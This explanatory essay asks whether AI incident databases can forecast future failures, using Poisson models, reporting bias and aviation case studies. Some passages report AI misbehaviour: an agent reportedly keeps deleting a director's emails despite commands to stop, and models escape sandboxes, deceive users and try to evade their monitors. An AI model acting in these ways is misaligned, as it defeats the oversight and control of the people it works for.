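# Can past AI failures predict future ones when the systems keep changing?

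## What a forecast from past failures assumes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to doing so. Several organisations keep public databases of incidents, which insurers, regulators and developers would like to use to estimate how future systems will fail. The largest database holds thousands of entries, but none of the catastrophes that most worry risk analysts, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of human control over an AI system, has happened yet. What this record implies about the next model depends on whether that model's failures will come from the same failure process as the last model's. A failure process is the mechanism, treated as random, that determines how often failures happen and how large they are.

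A forecast needs a few quantities that people often confuse. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, such as the number of conversations, flights, or tasks done by an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, without a person approving each one). The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. If a chatbot invents a source in 200 of 100,000 conversations, its failure rate is two per thousand. If people then use it twice as much and nothing else changes, the number of failures doubles but the rate stays the same. Severity is how much harm one failure does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows safety engineering in treating risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. Tail risk is the part of that risk that comes from failures far more severe than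 almost all those on record.

### What the databases hold

Incident numbers in the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Each entry covers one event, however many articles describe it. In March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played an important role. A near harm counts only if something outside the system averted the damage. For example, the database would include a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The database therefore contains little information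 about how often built-in safeguards were needed.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much bigger, with about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, fills it automatically from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of articles into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The total is therefore not a count of harms. For example, it includes as a hazard a speech in which the head of MI6 warned of catastrophic AI risks. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, which dates from 2019 and covers controversies about algorithms and automation as well as incidents.

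MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to grade the severity of each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for ten types of harm. This grading is difficult even for experts. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

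The collections do not share a definition of an AI "incident". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. The collections also lack data on how much the systems are used. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of use. The counts may grow because of more use or more reporting, as well as more failures.

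### Counting failures and adding up losses

The usual starting point for rare events is the Poisson process. It assumes that failures come one at a time, that failures in one stretch of use make failures in another neither more nor less likely, and that the failure rate, written λ (lambda), is constant. Over an amount of exposure t, the expected number of failures is λ times t, and the probability of exactly k failures is

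P(N = k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

Here N is the number of failures, e is the constant 2.718…, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For k = 0 the formula becomes e^(−λt), the chance of no failures. A system that fails on average once per million tasks will fail on average three times in three million tasks, and has about a 5% chance of not failing in that many.

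This model treats all failures alike. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take from the insurance literature a version that also covers their size, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

- X(t) is the total loss over exposure t.
- N(t) is the number of failures in that exposure, which follows a Poisson process.
- Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from the first failure, the second, and so on.

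Each loss is a random draw from one severity distribution, G, where G(z) is the share of failures that do damage of z or less. The draws do not depend on one another or on how many failures there are. The expected total loss is then λt times the average loss per failure. The chance of at least one failure worse than some threshold z is

1 − e^(−λt(1 − G(z)))

When z is very high, this is the tail risk. It depends on how much people use the system, how often it fails, and what share of its failures are that bad. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even this basic model is hard to use, because nobody can write down G without knowing something about what could go wrong.

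### What has to stay the same

To carry λ and G forward from past data, the forecaster needs the process to be stationary. A process is stationary if shifting any set of stretches of exposure forward by any equal amount leaves the joint probabilities for the number and sizes of the failures in each stretch unchanged. A run of bad weeks does not refute this, because a stationary process is still random. A rising number of failures per year does not refute it either if use rises in step, because the shift is along exposure, not the calendar.

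AI systems can break the condition in four different ways.

The failure rate, λ, can change while the type and severity of failures stay the same. Suppose one model version (a fixed combination of weights, instructions, tools and safeguards) invents a court case in one legal brief per hundred, and the next version does so in one per thousand. λ has fallen tenfold, but each invented case causes the same embarrassment in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance with several insurers among its contributors, cites sustained gains across model generations on benchmarks of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Such gains would tend to lower λ.

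The severity distribution, G, can also shift. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting worse, and they contrast the refund policies that chatbots made up in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025 and 2026. A few lawsuits are weak evidence of a trend, and their claims are only allegations. Still, someone who had fitted G to the refund cases would have had no basis for pricing a claim over a death.

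New failure modes, each with its own mechanism, can add to the old ones. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a February 2026 case in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director despite commands to stop. A chatbot without access to a mailbox cannot fail this way, so no amount of data from such chatbots could have shown how often this failure would occur.

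Finally, the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions a system encounters in use, can change. Atherton's list includes Waymo robotaxis that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones, and one that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. If driving software has a fixed chance of error on a dry street and a higher fixed chance on a flooded one, its overall failure rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often it drives on each. If the operator then moves the fleet to a city where streets flood more often, the overall rate rises even though the code stays the same.

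A product launch can bring several of these changes at once. When a company turns a chatbot into an agent, it alters the model and gives it tools and new kinds of work, and the later incident record will not show which change had which effect.

### Three million uses without a failure

The effect of replacing a model is easiest to see when the record contains no failures. Suppose a developer has logged n independent uses of a system without a particular kind of dangerous failure. If each use had a probability p of failing in that way, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

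If a system has completed n tasks without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3 million tasks, the bound is one in a million. If the true rate were higher, a run of 3 million tasks without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on how many tasks the system will handle in the future. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could fail ten times a day and still be within the bound.

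Now suppose that half of the three million uses were of a model that the developer has since replaced. The current model has only 1.5 million uses without a failure, so the bound on its failure rate is two in a million. The old figure of one in a million now bounds only the average of the two models' rates, and the current model could be worse than that average if the old one was flawless. For a model that comes out next month, n is zero and there is no bound. The developer may have good reasons to think that the new model resembles the earlier ones in the relevant respect, but the three million uses don't provide those reasons.

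Trials may not be independent even when the model stays the same. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how a newly discovered prompt injection, a text that hijacks an AI system's instructions, could spread through the tools of many customers at once. Until someone discovers it, all those customers are safe for the same reason, so their millions of uses without incident count as far fewer independent trials. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, which makes shared flaws a serious concern. The rule also assumes that no failures occurred, but a log without failures may mean only that nobody noticed one.

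### When one loss outweighs the rest

Severity makes the problem harder when losses follow a distribution in which the rare large ones matter more than all the common small ones. Carpenter and colleagues mention the exponential distribution as a simple choice for G. Unlike these distributions, it typically makes the largest of a thousand losses only seven or eight times the average, and less than 1% of the total, so a forecaster who has seen a thousand losses has seen nearly the full range that matters.

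In one heavy-tailed distribution, by contrast, losses start at $1,000 and the chance of exceeding any amount falls tenfold whenever the amount grows tenfold. Of a thousand failures, about 900 will cost less than $10,000, about 90 between $10,000 and $100,000, about nine between $100,000 and $1 million, and about one more than that. The 999 smaller losses add up to roughly $7 million, and there is about a one in ten chance that the largest loss exceeds $10 million, more than all the others combined. Because the distribution's long-run average is infinite, the average of the observed losses never stabilizes, however many there are. This example is extreme, and nobody has established how heavy the tail of AI losses is. Finding out would require data on many large losses, which the record lacks.

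The absence of a catastrophe among past incidents rules out little. With none among some 1,700 incidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,700, or about one in 570, on the share of incidents that are catastrophic. According to Atherton, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At that pace, nearly 600 a year, the bound allows about one catastrophe a year. The data don't fully support even this bound, because the calculation treats the entries as independent draws from an unchanging process, and Atherton warns that each batch partly reflects what the editors chose to research.

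Carpenter and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, which they call the "Lucretius problem" after the writer Nassim Taleb: believing that nothing can happen that is worse than the worst event on record. They suggest that the distribution of harm may be non-stationary, meaning it changes over time, so that its maximum keeps rising or very bad events become more likely. Some extreme value models let the tail of the distribution change over time, but fitting them also requires data on extreme events.

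### The gap between incidents and catastrophes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It covers catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with some forms of loss of control. It describes two uses for incident data: setting a risk model's initial values and testing its predictions against past events.

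Both uses run into problems. Participants complained that developers publicise successes more readily than failures, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Reports often establish that something happened, but not which tools or capabilities the AI system displayed. The portals that track software vulnerabilities usually omit AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers adopt AI, it also gets harder to establish a baseline for how often they would have succeeded without it.

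Better reporting could ease most of these problems, but it would not fix the one that Jackson and colleagues treat as fundamental. Nobody can show that an AI risk model is valid without checking it against real outcomes, and the model is built to help avoid those outcomes. An engineer can check a flood risk model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models cover have not occurred, and nobody has documented the near misses well. Insurers face the same problem when they estimate how many losses would occur together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* finds no loss data for fitting these estimates and sees no option except analogy with cloud outages, compromised software suppliers and botched model updates.

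Most of the 148 incidents in Atherton's roundup involve mechanisms quite unlike those of a biological attack. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and fabricated citations and similar errors in formal records for 19. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. These groupings are editorial and don't measure how often each kind of incident occurs. Still, more data on deepfake scams would improve an estimate of λ for those scams but do little to improve one for biological attacks.

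Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes. Modellers can vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the conclusions hold, or test single links of a causal chain by experiment, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge. They can also write down the assumption behind each number and watch for events that invalidate it. The workshop did not settle how often to revise a risk model, but participants generally agreed that revisions should be made when the evidence changes substantively, not just at fixed intervals. The release of a much more capable AI model would plausibly be one such change. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so it would double about three times between yearly revisions of a risk model.

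## More failures, more use or more reporting

Public counts of AI incidents are mostly rising. There are three possible reasons: people use AI systems more, the systems fail more often per use, or more of the failures come to public attention. The expected count for a period is the product of three factors:

C = E × λ × r

Here C is the expected number of reported failures, E is exposure, λ is the failure rate, and r is the probability that someone notices a failure and reports it somewhere the database covers.

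Suppose that in one year use grows by 50%, each failure becomes 1.6 times as likely to be reported, and the failure rate per use falls by 17%. The number of reported failures then roughly doubles (1.5 × 1.6 × 0.83 = 1.99), even though the systems have become safer per use. The number of actual failures rises by about 25% (1.5 × 0.83), so an insurer that covered all of them would pay out more often.

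A longer series of counts would not separate the factors. If failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ and each one independently reaches the database with probability r, the reported failures also follow a Poisson process, with rate λr. Any two sets of factors with the same product then give every count the same probability, so the counts cannot be evidence for one set over the other.

Reporting also makes failures look more serious on average than they are, because people are more likely to report the serious ones. Suppose a system fails 1,000 times with trivial consequences and ten times with serious ones. If 1% of the trivial failures and half of the serious ones reach a database, it will hold ten trivial entries and five serious ones. A third of the entries are serious, compared with about 1% of the failures. If people later report a larger share of the trivial failures, the average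 entry will become milder even though the failures have not changed.

### How three collections count

In the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage, incidents rose about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). The first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. In the database's regular roundups, Atherton logged 101 new entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, and 148 from May to July 2026. The entry numbers imply another 109 from February to April. By 21 September, the latest entry on the *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1,697. That was 79 more in about seven weeks, close to the pace of the previous quarter.

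Part of the increase from 109 to 148 entries comes from where the editors looked. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through local coverage for earlier cases that the international press had missed. Kosovo appears in 13 of the 148 titles, a number equal to a third of the increase. The batch also includes much older events, such as a 2021 arrest in Maryland, so a rise in entries in one quarter doesn't show that more incidents happened in that quarter.

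Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the longer trend too. Journalists cover only some incidents, and only some of those reach the database. Since 2023, more than a third of the entries have involved an unknown AI developer. Even complete usage data for every product would not give a failure rate for these entries, because nobody knows which product's usage to divide by.

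The OECD's automated monitor held about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 18,712 around the start of November. It gained some 1,660 entries in about six weeks, almost as many as the AI Incident Database had recorded in its whole history by late September. The OECD notes that incidents have nonetheless fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison partly corrects for growth in AI coverage, but the share would also fall in a month with many stories about product launches and the stock market, regardless of how the systems behaved.

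A single entry in the OECD monitor can cover many incidents. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is one entry, based on a news story about more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control. The automatic sorting can also be inconsistent. The monitor lists a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as an AI incident, on the grounds that the hackers used AI to launder the money. Another entry from the same day, about Elon Musk's warning of future AI heists, attributes the same theft to human attackers "with no AI involvement".

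The 300 cases came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which covers only AI systems that act against their users' wishes or deceive them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Observatory's method. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI along with words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, according to how good the evidence was that an AI system had acted against its users' wishes or deceived them. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

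The monthly number rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. To check how much of this rise might reflect more talk about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with the number of posts that had passed the first filter, which grew 1.7-fold. If reporting grew only in line with those posts, the number of actual failures (E × λ) nearly tripled. But new coding models and OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, came out during those months, so exposure must have grown a lot. People may also have got better at posting convincing screenshots. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't count the interactions in which a model could have misbehaved and did not. They also found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents.

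The Observatory has since counted 306 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's 158, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because if the incidents were independent, a difference of about 20 between two such months would be ordinary, but not one of 148. The choice of June as the baseline matters more. The 319 incidents of February and March came over 32 days, or 10 a day, and July's rate was 9.9 a day. If the Observatory's methods stayed the same, July merely returned to the late-winter rate after a quiet June.

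*AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that most of the incidents did no significant harm, though researchers saw more severe signs of deception in a growing share of them. The British newspaper Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers who use AI at work. A similar failure in a hospital or a bank, where staff are less free to post screenshots, would be much less likely to be counted.

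### The companies' own cases

Reporting in September 2026 gave a clearer picture of how much the public counts leave out. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The sources described models that escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to get around the systems that monitor them. Many of the cases had not become public.

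The sources said most of the cases were not known to have caused harm in the real world, but the investigations were still going on and could still find harm. A few cases clearly affected outsiders. Mills mentions a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online. It remains unclear how many of the cases happened in real use, how many of the attempts succeeded, and how much damage the harmful ones did.

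By comparison, the Observatory's total for 2026 stood at 1,664 in late August, and the AI Incident Database added only 11 entries on agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse between May and July. Dividing the public number by the private one would not give r, because the gap between them reflects different definitions as well as missing reports. Some of the companies' cases come from tests in which the testers were trying to make the model misbehave. The Observatory excludes experiments, and the AI Incident Database would not accept a failed escape attempt that neither harmed anyone nor came close to doing so.

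The number of cases also depends on how much the companies test. AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills' sources. Anthropic reported that in one set of tests, where the task was impossible to complete without escaping the sandbox, its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A company that doubled its testing would find twice as many, even if the model stayed the same.

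More disclosure by companies could mislead anyone who extrapolates from the public record. Suppose the companies have 20,000 cases and 5% of them eventually become entries in the AI Incident Database. Those 1,000 entries would be more than twice the number the database added in the year to July 2026. The spike would show that the companies had disclosed more, but it might not be evidence that their models had got worse.

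### Data that would separate the factors

Developers can measure use by counting the tasks their agents run, but the counts are useful only if they are broken down in the same way as the failures, by type of task and model version. A total for all of a company's products would hide a shift from low-risk to high-risk work.

An audit of logs can estimate both λ and r. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 sessions at random from five million, and reviewers find 20 failures. The estimated failure rate is two per thousand, which implies about 10,000 failures across the five million sessions. If users publicly reported 50 of them, r is about 0.5%. Repeating the audit a year later would show whether λ or r had changed. Audits are much less effective for rare failures. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about three million sessions to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that happens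 once in a million.

Mandatory reporting could bring r close to 1 for the failures the law covers. As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Booth notes that the European and Californian rules apply only to the most serious incidents. Those incidents matter most for the tail, but the rules will not show how common smaller failures are. The threat of penalties can also discourage people from reporting, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that this is why few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability. When a new mandate does work, the count jumps suddenly, and an analyst who does not allow for this will mistake it for a jump in failures.

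A cheaper option is a fixed panel of sources, which means searching the same news outlets or platforms every month with the same terms and the same rules for what counts. This makes r less likely to change, so the trend in the count comes closer to the trend in actual failures, although r itself remains unknown. An analyst who also had usage figures could then estimate the trend in λ. The Observatory comes fairly close to a fixed panel, since it searches only X and follows a set procedure. But the people on X, and what they think is worth posting, can change even if the search does not.

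### Forecasting the yearly total

One published forecast extends the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database to 2030. It uses Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a draw from a Poisson distribution whose average changes over time. In simplified form,

ln(μ_t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Here μ_t is the expected number of incidents in year t, and a, b and c are numbers that the forecasters estimate from the data. The last term lets growth speed up after 2021, when the forecasters saw the counts begin to climb. Because the equation gives the logarithm of μ_t, the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year after 2021. The full model also gives recent years more weight and adjusts the results to prevent implausible dips. Its median forecast rises from 438 incidents in 2026 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% prediction interval for 2030 of roughly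 1,250 to 2,500.

The forecasters tested the model with rolling backtests, fitting it only to earlier years to predict each year from 2022 to 2024. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, while the database recorded 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the previous three years.

The predictions for one year ahead were fairly accurate, but there were only three, and all were too low. The forecasters also chose the width of the prediction intervals so that all three years would fall inside them, so that result is not evidence that the intervals are reliable. Accuracy one year ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy for 2030, which is several years beyond the data.

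The growth has continued so far. The database added 336 entries from the start of February to 21 September 2026, a pace of about 525 a year. The median forecast for 2026 was 438. The comparison is rough because some new entries concern older events.

The model extrapolates the product E × λ × r. The forecasters describe their results as forecasts of recorded incidents, and they note that one person compiled half of the reports in the database. Reaching a total of 1,902 in 2030 would therefore require someone to find and enter several times as many incidents as now. The forecast for 2030 could be right because AI systems fail more often or because the database hires more editors.

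An accurate total can also hide errors in the forecast for each type of incident. The forecast was for misinformation incidents to rise from 40 in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and for incidents involving discrimination and toxic content to rise from 26 to 37. But according to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination both fell in 2025, while the total kept growing.

The forecast is even less informative about catastrophes, because it has no severity distribution. Suppose one recorded incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe. The database recorded 462 incidents in the three backtest years, so the chance of seeing no catastrophe among them would have been 63%. If the true share were one in 10,000, the chance would have been 95%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower share. The backtest errors would be the same in both cases, because they depend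 only on the total number of incidents.

Yet the difference greatly affects the future risk. The median forecasts for 2026 to 2030 add up to about 5,200 incidents. If one incident in 1,000 is a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is over 99%. If one in 10,000 is, the chance is about 40%. Both calculations also assume that the share stays constant as AI systems change, which cannot be tested with yearly totals.

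## New kinds of failure when a technology changes: jet airliners and automated flight control

A system's total failure rate is the sum of the rates of its separate failure modes. A new technology makes some known modes rarer or more common, and it can also add modes that did not exist before. In symbols,

λ_new = c₁λ₁ + c₂λ₂ + … + c_mλ_m + ν

- λ₁ to λ_m are the rates of the m failure modes in the old record.
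- Each c is the factor by which the change multiplies that rate.
- ν (nu) is the combined rate of the new modes.

A failure mode is new relative to a record if its mechanism could not operate in the systems that produced the record. The record therefore puts no limit on how often the new mode might occur. Engineers can often measure the c's by testing how well the new technology prevents familiar failures, but they can't measure ν until someone has thought of the new mechanism.

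A system can become much safer and still fail in new ways. Suppose an old technology failed ten times per million uses, and its replacement reduces those failures to two but adds one of a new kind. The total falls by 70%, but a third of the remaining failures could not have appeared in the old technology's record.

Three cases from aviation test this distinction. Investigators worked out the mechanism in each of them, which rarely happens with AI incidents.

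### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. Its cabin therefore had to hold air at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the outside pressure, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then released it. After enough of these cycles, metal can crack under loads far smaller than would break it in one go, a process engineers call fatigue.

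On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up at about 27,000 feet near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. In a letter reproduced in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the head of the Air Registration Board, which assessed the safety of aircraft designs, assured the minister that modifications to the aircraft would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a second Comet broke up near Naples, at about the same height and after about the same time in the air, killing 21 people.

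The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water. Engineers repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure and then let it out, with each cycle imitating a flight. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would be mild and leave the evidence intact. With air, the cabin would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights before the test, and its skin split from the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

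The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board doubted that two cabins would fail so early if 3,060 flights was a typical life. The laboratory's engineers replied that the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine, while these three varied by a factor of little more than three. The Elba wreckage supported the engineers, because it showed that the cabin had burst first and had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window in the roof. The evidence for the Naples crash is weaker because nobody could salvage the wreckage, and the minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955).

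Fatigue was a known problem long before jet airliners. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, traces published work on it to 1837. Between 1949 and 1951, repeated bending by gusts caused the wings of several transport aircraft to fail unexpectedly early, and repeated-load tests of wings became normal. But nobody in the industry realised that cabins needed similar precautions until about the middle of 1952. A complete list of wing failures could have shown that repeated loads shorten the life of an aircraft's structure, but it would not have given a failure rate for cabins, which fail under a different load.

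The Comet's own flights were also poor evidence of the risk of cabin failure. Judging by its total flying hours, BOAC's fleet had made very roughly 8,000 flights without a cabin failure before the Elba crash. The rule of three, which is valid only if every flight carries the same risk, would put the failure rate below about one in 2,700 flights. But fatigue builds up with each flight, and most of the 8,000 were made by cabins that had flown fewer than 900 times, the lowest number at which one is thought to have failed.

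De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue, but the result misled the company. Both De Havilland and the Air Registration Board had believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure would never fail from fatigue in service. In July 1953, about a year after opinion began to shift, the company began repeatedly pressurizing a front section of the cabin that had already been through some 2,000 pressure cycles. After about 16,000 more, the metal cracked at the corner of a window. The section had lasted more than 20 times as many cycles as any Comet had then flown, and the company took this as proof of an ample safety margin.

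The section had survived so long partly because of the earlier strength tests. At twice the working pressure, the metal at the window corners had stretched permanently, which lowered the stress there in every later cycle. Passenger aircraft had not undergone these tests, so the company had tested a stronger cabin than the one it sold. The section also lacked some windows and had a stiff bulkhead across its open end. The court did not blame the company, given what engineers knew at the time. A 1956 British rule, quoted by Aerossurance, requires repeated-load tests on a complete cabin that has not previously undergone strength tests.

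### The autopilot at Strasbourg

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with far more automation than earlier airliners. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both settings used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The captain had planned a descent of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed is about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute.

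The flight recorder did not store which mode the crew had chosen, so the investigators had to infer it. The autopilot starts easing off the dive when the rate of descent comes within a certain margin of its target. The margin is normally 350 feet per minute, but on this flight it was 1,050, because extending the flaps had made the aircraft climb just as the crew ordered the descent. The recording showed the autopilot starting to ease off at about 2,250 feet per minute, which fits a target of 3,300 in vertical speed mode. In angle mode it would have started earlier, at about 1,965. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) therefore treats vertical speed mode as almost certain. The crew probably thought they were in angle mode, but nothing they said on the voice recording settles the question.

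Automation changed the kinds of error that were possible. A pilot who flies a descent by hand keeps adjusting the aircraft's nose and engines to stay on the path. The typical errors are small but grow if the pilot stops paying attention. An autopilot nearly eliminates these errors, and the A320's autopilot held a chosen vertical speed to within about 50 feet per minute. But the pilot now gives a single instruction, and its meaning depends on the autopilot's mode. If the pilot is wrong about the mode, the autopilot flies the wrong descent as accurately as it would the right one, and the pilot has to notice the error on the displays.

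At Strasbourg, several things made the mode error harder to notice. Air traffic control had changed the crew's plan late in the flight, and they were busy lining up with the runway. They had used heading mode for the turn, and the A320 paired that mode with vertical speed, so they would have had to press a button to switch modes before descending by angle. The screens showed a map of their horizontal position but no equivalent picture of their height above the terrain. They hit a mountain about 45 seconds after starting the descent.

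Whether this kind of failure was new depends on how broadly it is described. Crews had flown working aircraft into the ground for decades, which investigators call "controlled flight into terrain". Under that description, it was a known kind of failure whose rate might have changed. Under a narrower one, a pilot confusing two descent modes, it could happen only in aircraft that had those modes. The broad category is useful for choosing defences, since a ground-proximity alarm can help whatever the reason for the descent. The United States averaged 2.8 such crashes a year in the five years before 1975, when airlines were installing these alarms, and had only eight in the fifteen years from 1975 to 1989. Air Inter had not fitted them, because early versions gave too many false alarms and French law did not require them.

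Predicting how often crews would confuse the modes requires the narrower description of the failure, and the certification flights provided little data on it. Observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and 16 more on 20 simulator flights, but none involved confusion about modes. By the rule of three, 70 flights without such an error show only that it happens on fewer than about 4% of flights, or one in 23. Even that bound may be too low, because the Commission could not establish for certain which modes the crews had used. If they seldom used the descent modes in question, there were far fewer than 70 chances for the error to occur.

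The French authorities warned airlines about the two modes within a month of the crash, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993). The display was later changed to show vertical speed as "-3300". The Commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) finds that many of the same weaknesses in how the screens show modes applied, to some degree, to all new-generation aircraft, because manufacturers had adopted similar designs.

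### The 737 MAX

In 2017, Boeing's 737 MAX entered service with larger engines mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor gave a false high reading, the software would push the nose down in normal flight. It could do so for almost ten seconds at a time, and start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

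On 28 October 2018, mechanics at Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, replaced this sensor on one aircraft with a badly calibrated one. On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, helped by a third pilot who was travelling in the cockpit, cut the electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the power cut or the stall warning that had continued through the flight. The next morning the aircraft took off with another crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the contributing factors. The earlier flight had come close to the same crash, and engineers could have grounded the aircraft if they had known what happened.

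Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but had treated this as a known kind of failure. Stabilisers on earlier 737s could also move when they should not, and pilots had a checklist for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed crews would recognise the problem and respond as they had been trained to. Boeing's simulator tests had not included the false sensor reading, which set off several other alarms at once. The tests therefore measured how well pilots handled the old failure rather than the new one that occurred over the Java Sea. Boeing had not told the pilots on that flight that MCAS existed.

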